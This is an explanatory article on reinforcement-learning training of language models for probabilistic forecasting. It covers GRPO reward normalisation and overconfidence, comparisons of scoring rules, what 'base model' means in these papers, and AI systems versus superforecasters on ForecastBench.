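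The training algorithm can undo the benefits of a reward for honest forecasts. GRPO, a common method, generates several forecasts for the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10% and the model generates two forecasts, 0% and 10%. The 10% forecast has the better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.10, because it scores slightly worse when the event doesn't happen and much better when it does. But with two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between their rewards the same size in both cases. The 0% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, so the training favors it.

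The 2025 study found such overconfidence in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, that share was 7.9%.

The August 2026 study compared five rewards, all of which make honest forecasting the best strategy. They penalize errors differently across the probability range, so a limited number of training steps can produce different results with each. The study left out the KL penalty so that only the score would determine the best forecast. The Brier reward gave the best Brier score (0.1648), and the log reward gave the lowest calibration error. A reward that concentrates on forecasts near 50% gave the worst Brier score (0.1731), though this was still better than no training. The study used only one training run per reward, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

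Much of the improvement seems to come from better calibration rather than a better ability to tell which events will happen. With the log reward, calibration error fell by more than half, but the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't rose only from 72.5% to 74.1%. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and training shifted the model's forecasts lower, so some of the gain may come from learning how often the answer to such questions is yes. Always answering 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

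In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), fine-tuning Microsoft's Phi-4 on real outcomes improved its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200. As a control, the same training with randomly assigned outcomes improved the score to 0.214, so about a third of the gain required no correct information about events.

However, training can improve both a model's calibration and its ability to rank likely outcomes above unlikely ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models how likely it was that a scientific hypothesis would find support. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%. A model trained on such judgments ranked the pairs correctly 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177.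 Rescaling the untrained models' probabilities brought their calibration close to that of the trained ones but could not improve their ranking. Only the improvement in calibration carried over to other fields of science.

### What "base model" means in forecasting papers

All three of Turtel and colleagues' starting models were already post-trained, so these gains do not show that post-training beats pretraining. In these papers, "base" means the model before the forecasting training. The 2025 paper calls DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B its base model, although DeepSeek made it by training the base version of Qwen2.5 on 800,000 reasoning examples. *Future-as-Label* calls Qwen3 32B a "pretrained baseline", but the version it used already reasons before answering.

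A large gain from forecasting training could therefore come partly from undoing harm caused by general post-training. If general post-training had raised a model's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.22 and forecasting training brought it back to 0.18, the paper would report an improvement of 0.04, although the model would be no better than after pretraining. Qwen3 32B has no public base version, so outside researchers can't rule this out. The base version of Qwen2.5 14B is public, so researchers could test it on the same 1,265 Polymarket questions to get the missing comparison for the 2025 study.

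The experiments show that reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a model's probabilities worse. The effect depends on what the training rewards, as it does with fine-tuning on human choices.

### Superforecasters and systems that search

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about future events. In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google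 DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out in April that superforecasters still led clearly on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's system had passed them on those questions by July. *Not So Fast*, also from Good Judgment, objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from how they did then. That objection still applies, though the institute planned a new round for fall 2026.

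On market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price by August, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. These two may perform similarly on market questions partly because both stay near the market price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains models to forecast with search, hides the price from them because every model that could see it converged on the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it.

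None of this settles whether post-training made the models' immediate probabilities worse, because the leading systems don't rely on those alone. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review the reasoning. A base model can't reliably carry out this procedure, so post-training could make a model's immediate probabilities worse and still make the whole system much more accurate.

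Search can improve forecasts a great deal, because a model often lacks the information it needs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to match Polymarket prices from short news summaries. Both improved quickly and then stopped, and the paper concludes that the summaries were limiting further improvement. Unaided models also have weaknesses other than missing news. Douven compared each model with the market price on the day the model's training data ended, when traders had no later news either, and the models were still much less accurate.

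Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cites an estimate that search and combined forecasts put AI systems about nine months ahead of "base models", which here means models without these additions. The estimate does not measure the effect of post-training.

ForecastBench also could not have detected the errors that Merrill and colleagues found, since forecasters answered each question with a single probability. The institute planned to add quantile questions in fall 2026. These would show whether search and reasoning prevent extreme forecasts of growth, but the leaderboard would still compare finished systems.

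Researchers could isolate the effect of post-training by having a post-trained model collect articles on each question, then giving the same articles to that model and its base version. They could compare the probabilities the two models assign to "yes" and "no" immediately after the articles. In a separate run, they could let the post-trained model reason before answering, to see how much of any loss in forecast quality it can recover.
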